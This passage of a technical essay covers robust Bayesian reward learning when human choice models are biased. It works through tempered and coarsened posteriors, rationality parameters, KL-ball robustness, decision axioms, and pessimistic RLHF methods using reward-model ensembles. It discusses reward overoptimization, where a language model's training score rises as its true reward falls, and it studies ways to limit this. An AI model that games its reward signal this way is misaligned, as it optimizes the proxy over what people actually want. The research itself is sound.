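Miller and Dunson's simplest example tests whether an experiment's success rate is exactly one half. Small errors in the procedure have shifted the observed rate to 51%. With enough trials, the ordinary posterior probability that the rate is one half approaches zero. To tolerate a shift of about 2 percentage points, Miller and Dunson set m to 1/(2 × 0.02²), which is 1,250. The coarsened posterior then favours one half however many trials they add. If the observed rate is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior correctly favours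 the alternative.

The designer therefore needs to know the corruption's rough size but not its direction. In the length example, the divergence between real and predicted behaviour at the true reward is 0.46, which suggests an m of 1/0.46, or about 2, so a million clicks would count as about two. That is sensible given such a large bias, but it discards almost all the information the clicks carry about the person's values. With m = 1,250, the posterior would stay centred near the wrong value, +1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

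If nobody knows the size of the corruption, the designer usually tries many values of m and looks for the point where the fit stops improving much. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) report in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that this can require dozens of runs of a slow sampling algorithm. They also report that coarsening is often robust in their experiments but has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple cases. Because w depends on n, the designer also has to return to the original prior whenever new clicks arrive.

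*Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) measures distance with total variation instead of KL. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The method approximately maximizes the corresponding coarsened likelihood by re-weighting the data points. Re-weighting suits a dataset with some bad points, but it corrects little when the biased clicks already fit the model.

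### When tempering changes the policy

The expected-value rule uses only the posterior's mean reward function, so tempering can change its choice only by moving that mean. In the log-odds between two candidates, w multiplies the term that grows with the number of clicks. A positive w can't change that term's sign, so with enough clicks the posterior favors the same candidate as it would without tempering. Ten comparisons from the skimmer gave odds of about 30,000 to 1 for the wrong reward function. At w = 0.5 they give about 180 to 1, and it takes twenty comparisons to reach 30,000 to 1.

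The same holds for a continuous reward parameter. Ray and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in large samples, a fixed w rescales the posterior variance and leaves the mean unchanged. They also find that if w shrinks as data accumulate, the posterior still narrows as long as w shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but its mean stays close to the best-fitting estimate, relative to sampling error, only if w shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. In a coarsened posterior, w is about m/n for large n, so the mean can stay well away from the best fit indefinitely.

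Predictions are just as insensitive to w. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that once the posterior concentrates, tempered posteriors with any w in a fixed positive range give almost the same predictions as the single best-fitting parameter, even if the model is wrong. In simulations they varied w from 0.01 to 100, and over most of that range the prediction error hardly changed, even for moderate sample sizes. Choosing w by its predictions is therefore ill-defined, because many values are equally good. In small samples, cross-validation usually selected an extreme w that ignored either the data or the prior.

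McLatchie and colleagues make an exception for small samples. If a person chooses the longer answer in all three of their comparisons, the best-fitting model predicts that they always will, and any finite w does better because it keeps some influence from the prior. Lee and colleagues add that a fixed training set with a growing held-out set can still provide information about w. The theorem also doesn't cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate, or Bayesian neural networks, which don't meet its assumptions. A reward model with thousands of weights and few comparisons per weight may therefore be more sensitive to w than the theorem suggests.

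When tempering moves the posterior mean, it moves it towards the prior. In the length example, suppose the designer's prior for the long answer's reward advantage has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior mean stays negative only if all the clicks together are given the weight of fewer than about nine. This requires a w below 0.009 with 1,000 clicks, and below 0.0009 with 10,000. A w of 0.4, like the one SafeBayes chose for the polynomials, would not change the decision.

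The improvement comes from the prior, which had the right sign. With a flat prior, the long answer would still score higher at every positive w. If the designer had expected the long answer to be 2 points better, tempering would have moved the mean further from the truth. So for someone maximizing expected value, tempering is worthwhile only if the prior is closer to the truth than the biased clicks are. Tempering also widens the posterior, which can affect the choice made under a pessimistic rule.

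The width of the posterior also matters if the system chooses its next question. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, study a search for the highest point of an unknown function, where each measurement guides the next. An overconfident model makes the search keep sampling near the best point found so far. In a one-dimensional demonstration, the search with w = 0.1 had reached the region of the highest peak by the tenth step, while those with w = 0.5 and w = 1 were still stuck elsewhere. But their bound on regret contains a term that keeps smaller values of w from always being better. They suggest adjusting w during the search, lowering it when prediction errors are larger than the model predicts and raising it when the errors shrink. In reward learning, the same idea could help a system ask about answers it would otherwise have dismissed, but the replies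 would still contain any bias that everyone shares.

### Lowering β is a different change

For Boltzmann choices, lowering the tempering weight w and lowering β have different effects. Lowering w multiplies the whole log-likelihood by a constant, while lowering β changes the probabilities that each reward function predicts, and so can change which one fits best. For ratings with Gaussian noise, trusting the data less is the same as assuming more noise. Li and Luo show that tempering by w is equivalent to dividing the assumed noise variance by w.

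In the South African example with β = 1, the evidence favors neither of the two candidate reward functions if a person clicks the longer answer about 60% of the time. At β = 0.5, this balance point falls to 56%. If someone clicks the longer answer 58% of the time, the posterior therefore settles on brevity at β = 1 and on informativeness at β = 0.5, a reversal that no positive w could produce.

In other cases, lowering β has almost no effect. If the rewards can take any scale and the prior is flat, halving β just doubles every fitted reward. Lowering β does have an effect if the prior has a fixed scale, or if there is only a short list of candidate rewards, as in the example. It also has an effect when the data mixes kinds of feedback, because lowering β for demonstrations alone changes how much they count relative to comparisons.

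Even merely rescaling the rewards can affect RLHF, because doubling them has the same effect as halving the penalty for departing from the language model's earlier behaviour. A designer who lowers β out of caution but leaves the penalty unchanged therefore gets a system that departs further from that behaviour.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested different values of β in small grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions. They first estimated β from simulated people pursuing four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each. They then collected five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and measured the regret of the policy with the highest posterior mean reward. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. With so little feedback, the prior still mattered, so a weaker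 update could improve the posterior mean.

Part of their explanation is that when β is too high, one slip can almost eliminate the true reward function from the posterior. This also fits the damage that Chan and colleagues found at β = 10.

Even when the person never errs, the true reward function doesn't always have the highest likelihood. Ghosal and colleagues argue that it does, whatever β the designer assumes, as another part of the explanation, but their proof compares the options under one reward function when it should compare reward functions. Suppose the chosen answer's true advantage is 2 points. A candidate reward function that makes it 5 points gives the same choice a higher probability at any finite positive β, so it has a higher likelihood. Underestimating β is a reasonable default when people make occasional slips, but the reversal at 58% shows that it isn't always safe.

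They also fitted β to simulated people with systematic biases. For demonstrations, this reduced regret when people were short-sighted or gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help when people were optimistic and overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for optimistic people varied more from one reward function to another, so an estimate from the known tasks was a poor guide to the unknown one. At some strengths of optimism, no reward function fitted the behaviour well at any β. Where fitting β helped, knowing the exact bias often helped much more.

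Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations for five reward functions, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. We can't conclude much about other tasks from seven people, and the method requires people to pursue a reward assigned to them.

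### A separate β for each comparison

Recent work varies β from one comparison to the next, using outside information about which choices are likely to be biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, asked a language model to judge how likely each preferred answer was to reflect a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. They converted that probability, D_i, into

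$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k\,(t - D_i)\big)$$

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0, and one that looks sound gets a β near 1.

They tested this on CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biased answers. In the simulated training labels, the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. Before training, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced that to about 1.7%, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Training with a separate β for each comparison instead raised it to 67.6%.

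The arithmetic of a single question explains why no fixed value worked. Let Δ be the fitted reward of the biased answer minus that of the correct one, and let β_b and β_c be the coefficients for the labels that favour each. Three biased labels and one correct label have a log-likelihood of

$$3 \log \sigma(\beta_b \Delta) + \log \sigma(-\beta_c \Delta)$$

Its slope at Δ = 0 is (3β_b − β_c)/2. If the two coefficients are equal, the slope is positive whatever their shared value, so the biased answer gets the higher reward. The correct answer gets the higher reward only if β_c is more than three times β_b. Giving each comparison its own learning rate w leads to the same threshold. In both cases the improvement comes from treating some clicks differently from others, which a single β or w can't do.

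This makes the judge's accuracy crucial. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to tune k and t, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic errors.

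These are more of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described, since someone has to decide which choices count as mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but defend the method for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. If people tend to favor long answers, a judge that also scores longer answers more highly would leave β high for many of the clicks that most need correcting.

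## Replacing one posterior with a set of distributions

Tempering leaves the designer with a single posterior, which will still converge on the wrong reward function given enough clicks if everyone shares a bias. In robust Bayesian analysis, the designer instead keeps several distributions and checks how much the choice of policy depends on which of them is right. The analysis has three steps.

1. State a set Γ of distributions over reward functions, all of which deserve to be taken seriously.
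2. For each policy, compute the range of expected rewards across the set, from

$$\underline{V}(\pi) = \min_{p \in \Gamma} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\big[V(\pi, \theta)\big] \quad \text{to} \quad \overline{V}(\pi) = \max_{p \in \Gamma} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\big[V(\pi, \theta)\big]$$

3. Choose a policy. If one has the highest expected reward under every distribution in Γ, take it. Otherwise gather more information, or use a rule such as maximin, which takes the policy with the highest lower end.

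Comparing policies by their separate ranges of expected reward can mislead. Suppose policy A has an expected reward of 5 and B has 4 under one distribution, while under another A has 3 and B has 2. The ranges overlap, but A is better under both distributions. The designer should therefore also compute the range of the difference in expected reward between the two policies.

If Γ contains the correct distribution, a policy earns at least the lower end of its range on average. This is the only guarantee, so it matters which distributions Γ includes.

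Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, trace the approach back to the early 1950s. It flourished from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, mostly as a way of checking the prior, then faded as better computing let statisticians fit more flexible models. They think it deserves another look because people now analyse large datasets with models they know are approximations.

### Priors, choice models and balls

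The designer can build Γ by keeping the choice model, updating each of a set of priors on the same clicks and collecting the posteriors. This guards against a badly chosen prior, but the protection soon fades as more clicks bring the posteriors together. In the length example, the short answer is worth 1 point more than the long one, but under the choice model the clicks fit best with the long answer 1 point ahead. Suppose the priors for the long answer's advantage are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and means from −2 to 2. After 25 clicks, the posterior means run from about 0.49 to 1.17. After 1,000 clicks, they run from 0.98 to 1.01, so all the priors lead to nearly the same wrong estimate.

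With a set of choice models, by contrast, each model produces its own posterior from the same prior and clicks, and these posteriors needn't converge. In the South African example, the same 58% click rate led to opposite conclusions at β = 1 and β = 0.5, so a designer who finds both values plausible ends up with two nearly certain posteriors that contradict each other.

The designer can also use a ball around one finished posterior, meaning every distribution within a chosen distance of it. The designer has to judge how far off the posterior might be but doesn't need a theory of what went wrong, so this method is easy to add to an existing system.

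### The worst distribution in the ball

Watson and Holmes measure distance with the KL divergence. Write p for the posterior p(θ | D). Their ball contains every distribution q with KL(q ‖ p) ≤ C, where C is the radius. To find the worst member for a policy π, charge a price λ for each unit of divergence and choose q to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[V(\pi, \theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

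This has the same form as the problem that produced the generalized posterior, with the policy's reward in place of the loss, and the same algebra solves it:

$$q^{*}(\theta) \propto p(\theta \mid D)\, \exp\big(-V(\pi, \theta)/\lambda\big)$$

The solution, called an *exponential tilt*, moves probability smoothly towards the reward functions under which the policy does badly. Each radius C corresponds to one value of λ, and a larger radius means a smaller λ.

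For a normal posterior the answer is simple. Suppose the policy's reward is θ itself, with posterior mean μ and standard deviation s. Multiplying the density by exp(−θ/λ) and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(\theta - \mu)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\theta}{\lambda} = -\frac{\big(\theta - (\mu - s^2/\lambda)\big)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}$$

so the tilted distribution is also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean lower by s²/λ. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s², which here is s²/(2λ²). Setting this equal to C gives a shift of s√(2C), and the worst mean in the ball is

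$$\mu - s\sqrt{2C}$$

A ball with C = 2 therefore subtracts two standard deviations, the same penalty that Petrik and colleagues criticized. It also ranks normally distributed rewards as CVaR does. CVaR at the 5% level corresponds to a C of about 2.1, because the worst 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. For posteriors that aren't normal, the formula still holds approximately when the ball is small, since Watson and Holmes show that the expected loss initially changes with tilting at a rate equal to the loss's variance.

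The formula includes the posterior's standard deviation but has no term for the choice model's errors. The next table applies the formula to the length example, where the posterior mean is 1 and the true value is −1.

| Number of clicks | Posterior standard deviation | Worst mean with C = 2 | C needed for the worst mean to reach the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 39 |
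| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 390 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 3,900 |

If the radius C is fixed, the distributions in the ball concentrate around the wrong value as clicks accumulate. For the ball to keep including distributions centred on the true value, C has to grow in proportion to the number of clicks, so the designer would have to trust the posterior less the more data it used. Robert and Rousseau (2016) raised this problem in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a comment on the proposal. They showed that when a large dataset has concentrated the posterior, the robust choice is nearly the same as the ordinary one unless C is very large. The analysis can then look robust even though the model is badly wrong.

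An identity in Watson and Holmes's own paper helps to explain this. The tilt can be moved from the posterior to the prior:

$$p(\theta \mid D)\, e^{-V(\pi,\theta)/\lambda} \;\propto\; p(D \mid \theta)\, \big[\,p(\theta)\, e^{-V(\pi,\theta)/\lambda}\,\big]$$

The worst distribution in the ball is thus the posterior of someone who started with a more pessimistic prior and used the same choice model. Because this worst case keeps the original likelihood, the ball is a less general allowance for error than it appears.

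Robert and Rousseau asked whether another measure of distance would behave differently. Total variation does, if rewards have a lower limit. A total variation ball lets a fixed share of the probability move anywhere, including to reward functions that the posterior has practically ruled out. If the share is 10% and the long answer's advantage can't fall below −5, the worst mean is about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, however many clicks there are. The ball still contains no information about length, and it penalizes every policy for its worst possible outcome.

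Watson and Holmes also tried a milder way to perturb the posterior, which gives its samples random weights and counts how often each option is best. They compared the two methods on a fictional choice between funding a vaccine and continuing to treat patients with drugs. Drug treatment had a slightly lower expected loss, but its loss varied more, so a very small KL ball was enough to reverse the choice. Under random weights, which can move probability in either direction, drug treatment remained at least as likely to be best as the vaccine.

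A reversal doesn't always make much difference to the expected loss. In Watson and Holmes's second example, on breast cancer screening, small balls changed which schedule was best, but the leading schedules had almost the same expected loss. They therefore distinguish between a robust decision, which stays the best choice when the model changes, and a robust loss, which stays about the same size.

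When a posterior consists of samples, both methods can only reweight those samples. After 1,000 clicks in the length example, the lowest of 100,000 samples would be about 0.7, so no choice of weights can bring the mean below that, let alone to −1.

### Keeping the bias in the set

Suppose the designer considers every choice model in which length adds b points to an answer's appeal, for b between 0 and 3. With a flat prior on the reward gap, each model gives a posterior centred on 1 − b. The posterior means therefore range from −2 to 1, which includes the true value of −1, and this range is the same for 25 clicks as for 25 million.

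The range stays wide because all these models predict the clicks equally well. If some predicted badly, the designer could drop them. Robert and Rousseau suggest a similar filter for balls, admitting only posteriors that can predict the observed data, but every model here would pass. To narrow the set, the designer needs another kind of evidence, such as the test described earlier in which people compare an answer with a padded version of itself.

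But if length has no effect on people's choices, the long answer is 1 point better, and a designer who gives the short answer to be safe loses that point every time. More clicks of the same kind will never correct the mistake.

The set also has to cover the kind of error that the choice model actually makes. If a designer varies β but leaves out length bias, the fitted advantage of the long answer is 1/β. This is positive for every positive β, so the long answer wrongly ranks higher under every posterior in the set.

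A designer who can say which values of b are likely can average over them, as in the wider Bayesian model described earlier. If the prior on b has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the posterior for the long answer's advantage after many clicks has mean 0.5 and a standard deviation close to 1. A ball with C = 2 around this posterior reaches down to about −1.5. The ball no longer shrinks to nothing as clicks accumulate, because the posterior now includes the uncertainty about b.

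### What the axioms justify

Economists have given maximin over a set of distributions its own foundation, which starts from an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Formenti (2026) recounts the example in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a thesis on players who distrust their own models of a game. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

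A set of distributions fits them. If the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. It is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which axioms lead to this rule. They kept most of the axioms behind expected value but weakened independence, so that mixing two options with a third has to preserve their ranking only if the third pays the same in every state. They also added *uncertainty aversion*, which says that someone who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, bets on black and on yellow each have a worst-case chance of 0, but someone who tosses a coin to choose between them has a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

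Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. The person's preferences determine the set, so a designer can't use the theorem to choose one. Bariletto and colleagues point out that the set's size combines how little the person knows with how much they dislike not knowing.

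The theorem assumes that a utility of 3 means the same in every state, but the comparisons used in reward learning don't determine the reward's zero point. Suppose the long answer's advantage over the short one ranges from −2 to 1. If every reward function scores the short answer at 0, the long answer's worst score is −2, and maximin picks the short answer. If every reward function instead scores the long answer at 0, the short answer's worst score is −1, and maximin picks the long answer. The designer has to either justify a choice of zero point before using maximin or use regret, which depends only on differences in reward.

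Maximin over Γ also assumes that Γ contains the correct distribution. Formenti uses *ambiguity* for doubt about which distribution in a set is correct when the person is confident that one of them is, and *misspecification* for doubt that any of them is. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) treat ambiguity as doubt about the prior over a family of models and misspecification as doubt about the models' likelihoods, a distinction that suits reward learning.

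Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give axioms for a rule that handles both. The decision maker lists the models they have substantive reasons to consider, as a government might list rival climate models. The rule also considers unlisted distributions, but charges for their distance from the list. With KL divergence as the distance, it scores a policy by

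$$\min_{q}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[V(\pi,\theta)\big] + \lambda \min_{p \in \Gamma} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\} \;=\; \min_{p \in \Gamma}\, -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-V(\pi,\theta)/\lambda}\big]$$

where p is a listed distribution and q can be any distribution. The less the decision maker trusts the list, the lower λ is. If Γ contains a single posterior, this is the ball with a price in place of a fixed radius.

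If λ is infinite, the rule ignores distributions outside Γ and becomes maximin over Γ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude *misspecification neutral*, and prove that it is the only version of their rule that always follows a ranking when all the models in Γ agree on it. So someone who uses maximin is cautious about which model is right but acts as though one of them is, which is a serious limitation for a designer who knows that they are all wrong.

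The axioms connect two rankings. The *dominance* ranking puts one policy above another only if the policy is better under every listed model, after an allowance for error specific to each model, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The *behavioural* ranking covers every pair, because the person eventually has to choose. The consistency axiom requires the behavioural ranking to follow the dominance ranking wherever the dominance ranking orders a pair. The caution axiom requires the person to choose a certain outcome over an uncertain option unless the dominance ranking favours the uncertain option.

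A cautious decision maker uses the lowest score among the listed models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, without caution, the decision maker can combine the models' scores in less extreme ways, including a Bayesian one. A designer could then allow for error within each choice model and still average across the models.

If the listed distributions are normal posteriors, with means μ_p and standard deviations s_p, the formula becomes

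$$\min_{p \in \Gamma}\Big\{ \mu_p - \frac{s_p^2}{2\lambda} \Big\}$$

As clicks accumulate, s_p goes to zero, and so does the allowance for unlisted errors. This allowance shrinks even faster than that of the KL ball of fixed radius, because it depends on the variance rather than the standard deviation. With enough clicks and a fixed λ, only the minimum over the listed choice models still protects against a bias that everyone shares.

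The axioms thus support a form of caution, but they don't show that it earns more reward when the choice model is wrong. They also take the list as given and leave λ to the user. The 2021 version of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* shows why it is hard to choose the list and λ separately. At a fixed λ, a longer list can lower the value of the best policy but not raise it. But a longer list may give the decision maker less reason to fear unlisted errors, which would justify a higher λ and could reverse the effect. A designer who adds length bias to the list should therefore reconsider λ, though the axioms don't determine how much to change it.

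### How large should the set be?

Watson and Holmes regard the choice of C as an open problem. They suggest, among other things, trying radii up to the point where 1% of the posterior samples carry 99% of the weight. For a normal posterior, even the largest of these radii moves the mean by less than five standard deviations. In the length example, the truth is 28 standard deviations from the posterior mean after 1,000 clicks.

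They also describe a method that Hansen and Sargent proposed in an earlier book. The user chooses how likely a statistical test should be to pick the wrong model, given the amount of data, and calculates the radius from that probability. The method makes more sense for choice models than for a finished posterior. No test on the clicks can distinguish a length pull of 2 points from a pull of 0, so both models would stay in the set. But a pull of 10 points would stay in too, so the designer would still need an outside reason to limit the size of the pull.

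Robert and Rousseau think that C is hard to set because KL balls are abstract, so nobody has intuitions or experience to draw on. They suggest limiting a quantity that people understand. A set of choice models allows this. For example, a designer can ask annotators to judge padded answers, find that length adds between 1 and 2.5 points, and use those limits. It is much harder to say what a divergence of 2 means for a posterior over thousands of reward weights.

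A set of distributions can be too large or too small to be useful. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, another comment on Watson and Holmes's paper, warn that if the set of possible errors is too large, the analysis may be of little use for the decision. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) makes the opposite complaint, that the original models often rest on strong assumptions which the neighbourhoods around them relax only modestly. That complaint applies to the KL ball in the length example.

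Robert and Rousseau also question how to interpret the ball. For a single dataset, any member of the ball is presumably the posterior from some prior and likelihood. But probably no fixed prior would produce the worst member as its posterior for every dataset. The worst member also changes with the policy, because the tilt depends on V(π, θ). They accept this for testing a policy that someone has already proposed, but find it hard to interpret as a way of choosing a new one.

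The minimax theorem partly answers the last objection. Under mild conditions, it applies if the designer can randomize between policies and the set is convex and closed. The maximin policy then also maximizes expected reward under one distribution in the set. The final choice therefore corresponds to a single belief, even though the calculation evaluates each policy under its own worst case. This makes the choice coherent, but gives no reason to think the belief is accurate.

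### Brittleness

If balls around posteriors miss the errors in the choice model, a natural alternative is to draw a ball around the whole Bayesian model, including the likelihood, and update every member. But Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) show in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* that Bayesian models can make the largest possible prediction error even when they are as close as desired to the process generating the data, measured by total variation or a similar distance. This can happen even after updating on an arbitrarily large number of observations of finite precision. In robust Bayes, a tiny ball can therefore produce a range of answers too wide to be useful.

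Hong and colleagues construct two choice models that differ only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. Such models can be close and still give different posteriors, because measures of closeness average over everything that might have happened, while Bayes' rule uses only the probability of what did happen.

Several points limit how much these brittleness results matter for reward learning. In a shorter paper, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), Owhadi and colleagues report that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Comparisons between a fixed list of answers meet that condition, but demonstrations with continuous actions don't. We also can't tell from a worst-case bound how often the worst case occurs. A designer can reasonably exclude choice models that change sharply in tiny intervals around the data, because they are implausible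 descriptions of a person.

None of this protects against a large, systematic bias. In the length example, each comparison has only two possible outcomes, but the posterior still concentrates on the wrong reward because the error in the choice model is large.

Owhadi and colleagues also conclude that learning and robustness conflict, as they do in the coarsened posterior. Using a set of choice models limits learning more selectively. The system can still learn about accuracy or tone from clicks, while the weight on length stays uncertain until someone measures the bias. But the designer has to know that length is a problem, because the set doesn't protect against biases that nobody has listed.

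## Choosing policies pessimistically, and when that corrects the error

Most of the cautious rules in use for choosing a policy take their worst cases from the reward posterior, or from a few reward models that stand in for it. They can guard only against errors that show up there, so they can miss errors caused by biases that nobody has listed.

### Mixing the average with the worst cases

The 2020 mixture of average reward and CVaR from Brown and colleagues is called BROIL, short for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning:

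$$\max_{\pi}\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi,\theta)\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_q\big[V(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

Here q is the share of worst cases and α is the weight on the average. In the South African example with q at 40%, the full answer beats the plain sentence when α is above about 24%.

CVaR looks awkward to optimize because the worst reward functions for one policy needn't be the worst for another. A standard identity gets around this:

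$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q[V] = \max_{u}\; \Big\{ u - \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, u - V)\big] \Big\}$$

The best u is the value at the edge of the worst share. For the full answer, it is 10, which gives 10 − 2.5 × 2.34 = 4.15. If the posterior consists of samples and the designer describes each policy by how often it visits each situation, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

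In one test, a factory had to decide at each of four stages of a machine's life whether to replace its parts. Keeping the old parts cost little on average but carried a small risk of a very large cost, and the risk grew as the machine aged. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these cost distributions and set q to 1%. The policy with the best average reward never replaced the parts, while the policy with the best CVaR always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. Mixtures of the two gave up a little average reward for much better worst cases. The test had no choice model that could be wrong, because the reward functions came straight from the prior.

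The linear program requires a list of every situation and exact knowledge of where each action leads. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a method that improves the policy in small steps. At each step, the method scores the current policy under every sampled reward function, finds the share of functions that give it the lowest scores, and gives those functions extra weight in the next update. With α at 0.8 and q at 5%, a reward function in that group counts six times as much as one outside it.

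They used those settings to teach a simulated robot to collect litter from only three comparisons between demonstrations. The preferred demonstrations also tended to stay in a white area, so the comparisons didn't show whether the person cared about the litter or the area. A robot that maximized the posterior mean reward collected 1.6 pieces per episode, and one that used the mixture collected 8.4. The mean reward function gave the white area and the litter roughly equal weight, so the first robot had little reason to pick anything up. Many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that guarded against them had no reason to stay there. Javed and colleagues report results for the best of the mixing weights they tried, which makes the method look better, but the gap is large. Pessimism worked because the posterior was wide and still included reward functions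 that gave the right behaviour.

### Pessimism over an ensemble of reward models

Developers of language models rarely compute a full posterior. They can train several reward models instead and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_K that an ensemble gives an answer:

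- the mean of the scores
- the minimum
- the mean minus c times the variance, where the designer picks c.

They wanted to measure *overoptimization*, in which the score used for training keeps rising while the true reward falls. Since nobody can observe people's true reward, they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in its place. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments the researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They optimized against these models using best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, for n up to 12,500, and using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself.

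With best-of-n, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty never overoptimized, but the mean did with noisy labels. With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the language model's earlier behaviour stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance fell.

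These results provide little evidence about a biased choice model. Random flips shrink the apparent gaps between answers but don't reverse their order, and the gold model had no bias relative to itself. The five small models were limited by noise and their own capacity, and using different random seeds can partly reveal both problems.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and a more varied ensemble. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each copy into a reward model five times for each task. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model. In one task, the system summarized Reddit posts and chose among its own drafts by best-of-n. Its summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single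 reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretrained model, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble.

Those two ensemble figures are for the plain mean. The rules differed little, but the mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Much of the benefit of an ensemble therefore seems to come from averaging away individual errors rather than from pessimism. The main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a second judge, a general language model not trained on those preferences. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more overoptimization than the first judge's.

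### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from one expression. It takes the earlier rule that charges a price of λ per unit of KL divergence from a posterior, and applies it to the reward of each answer, with distribution p, instead of to a whole policy:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

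This is harsher than scoring whole policies, since a different reward function can supply the worst case for each answer. Economists and financial mathematicians call the expression an *entropic risk measure*. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\lambda^2} - \cdots$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the answer's reward and κ₃ measures how lopsided its distribution is. As λ grows, everything after μ vanishes and the rule becomes the mean. As λ approaches zero, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the lowest score, and the rule becomes the minimum. For a normal distribution the series stops after the second term, which leaves the variance penalty.

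Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −3. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4.

| λ | Entropic formula | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 |

At λ = 0.25, the variance penalty gives a score far below the lowest score from any of the ten models. The paper acknowledges this failure but still recommends the variance version for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

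The paper suggests setting λ to the coefficient on RLHF's penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, which removes one setting to tune. It concedes that the two coefficients serve different purposes. Another drawback is that a designer who raises the departure penalty out of caution also raises λ, and so subtracts less for uncertainty about the reward.

The mathematics doesn't require the minus sign, so the designer needs some other reason to choose pessimism. The paper also gives a Bayesian argument that treats exp(r/λ) as the probability that an answer is optimal. For a normal distribution, that argument gives the mean *plus* the variance divided by 2λ, so uncertainty makes an answer more attractive.

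### A shared bias leaves no disagreement to penalize

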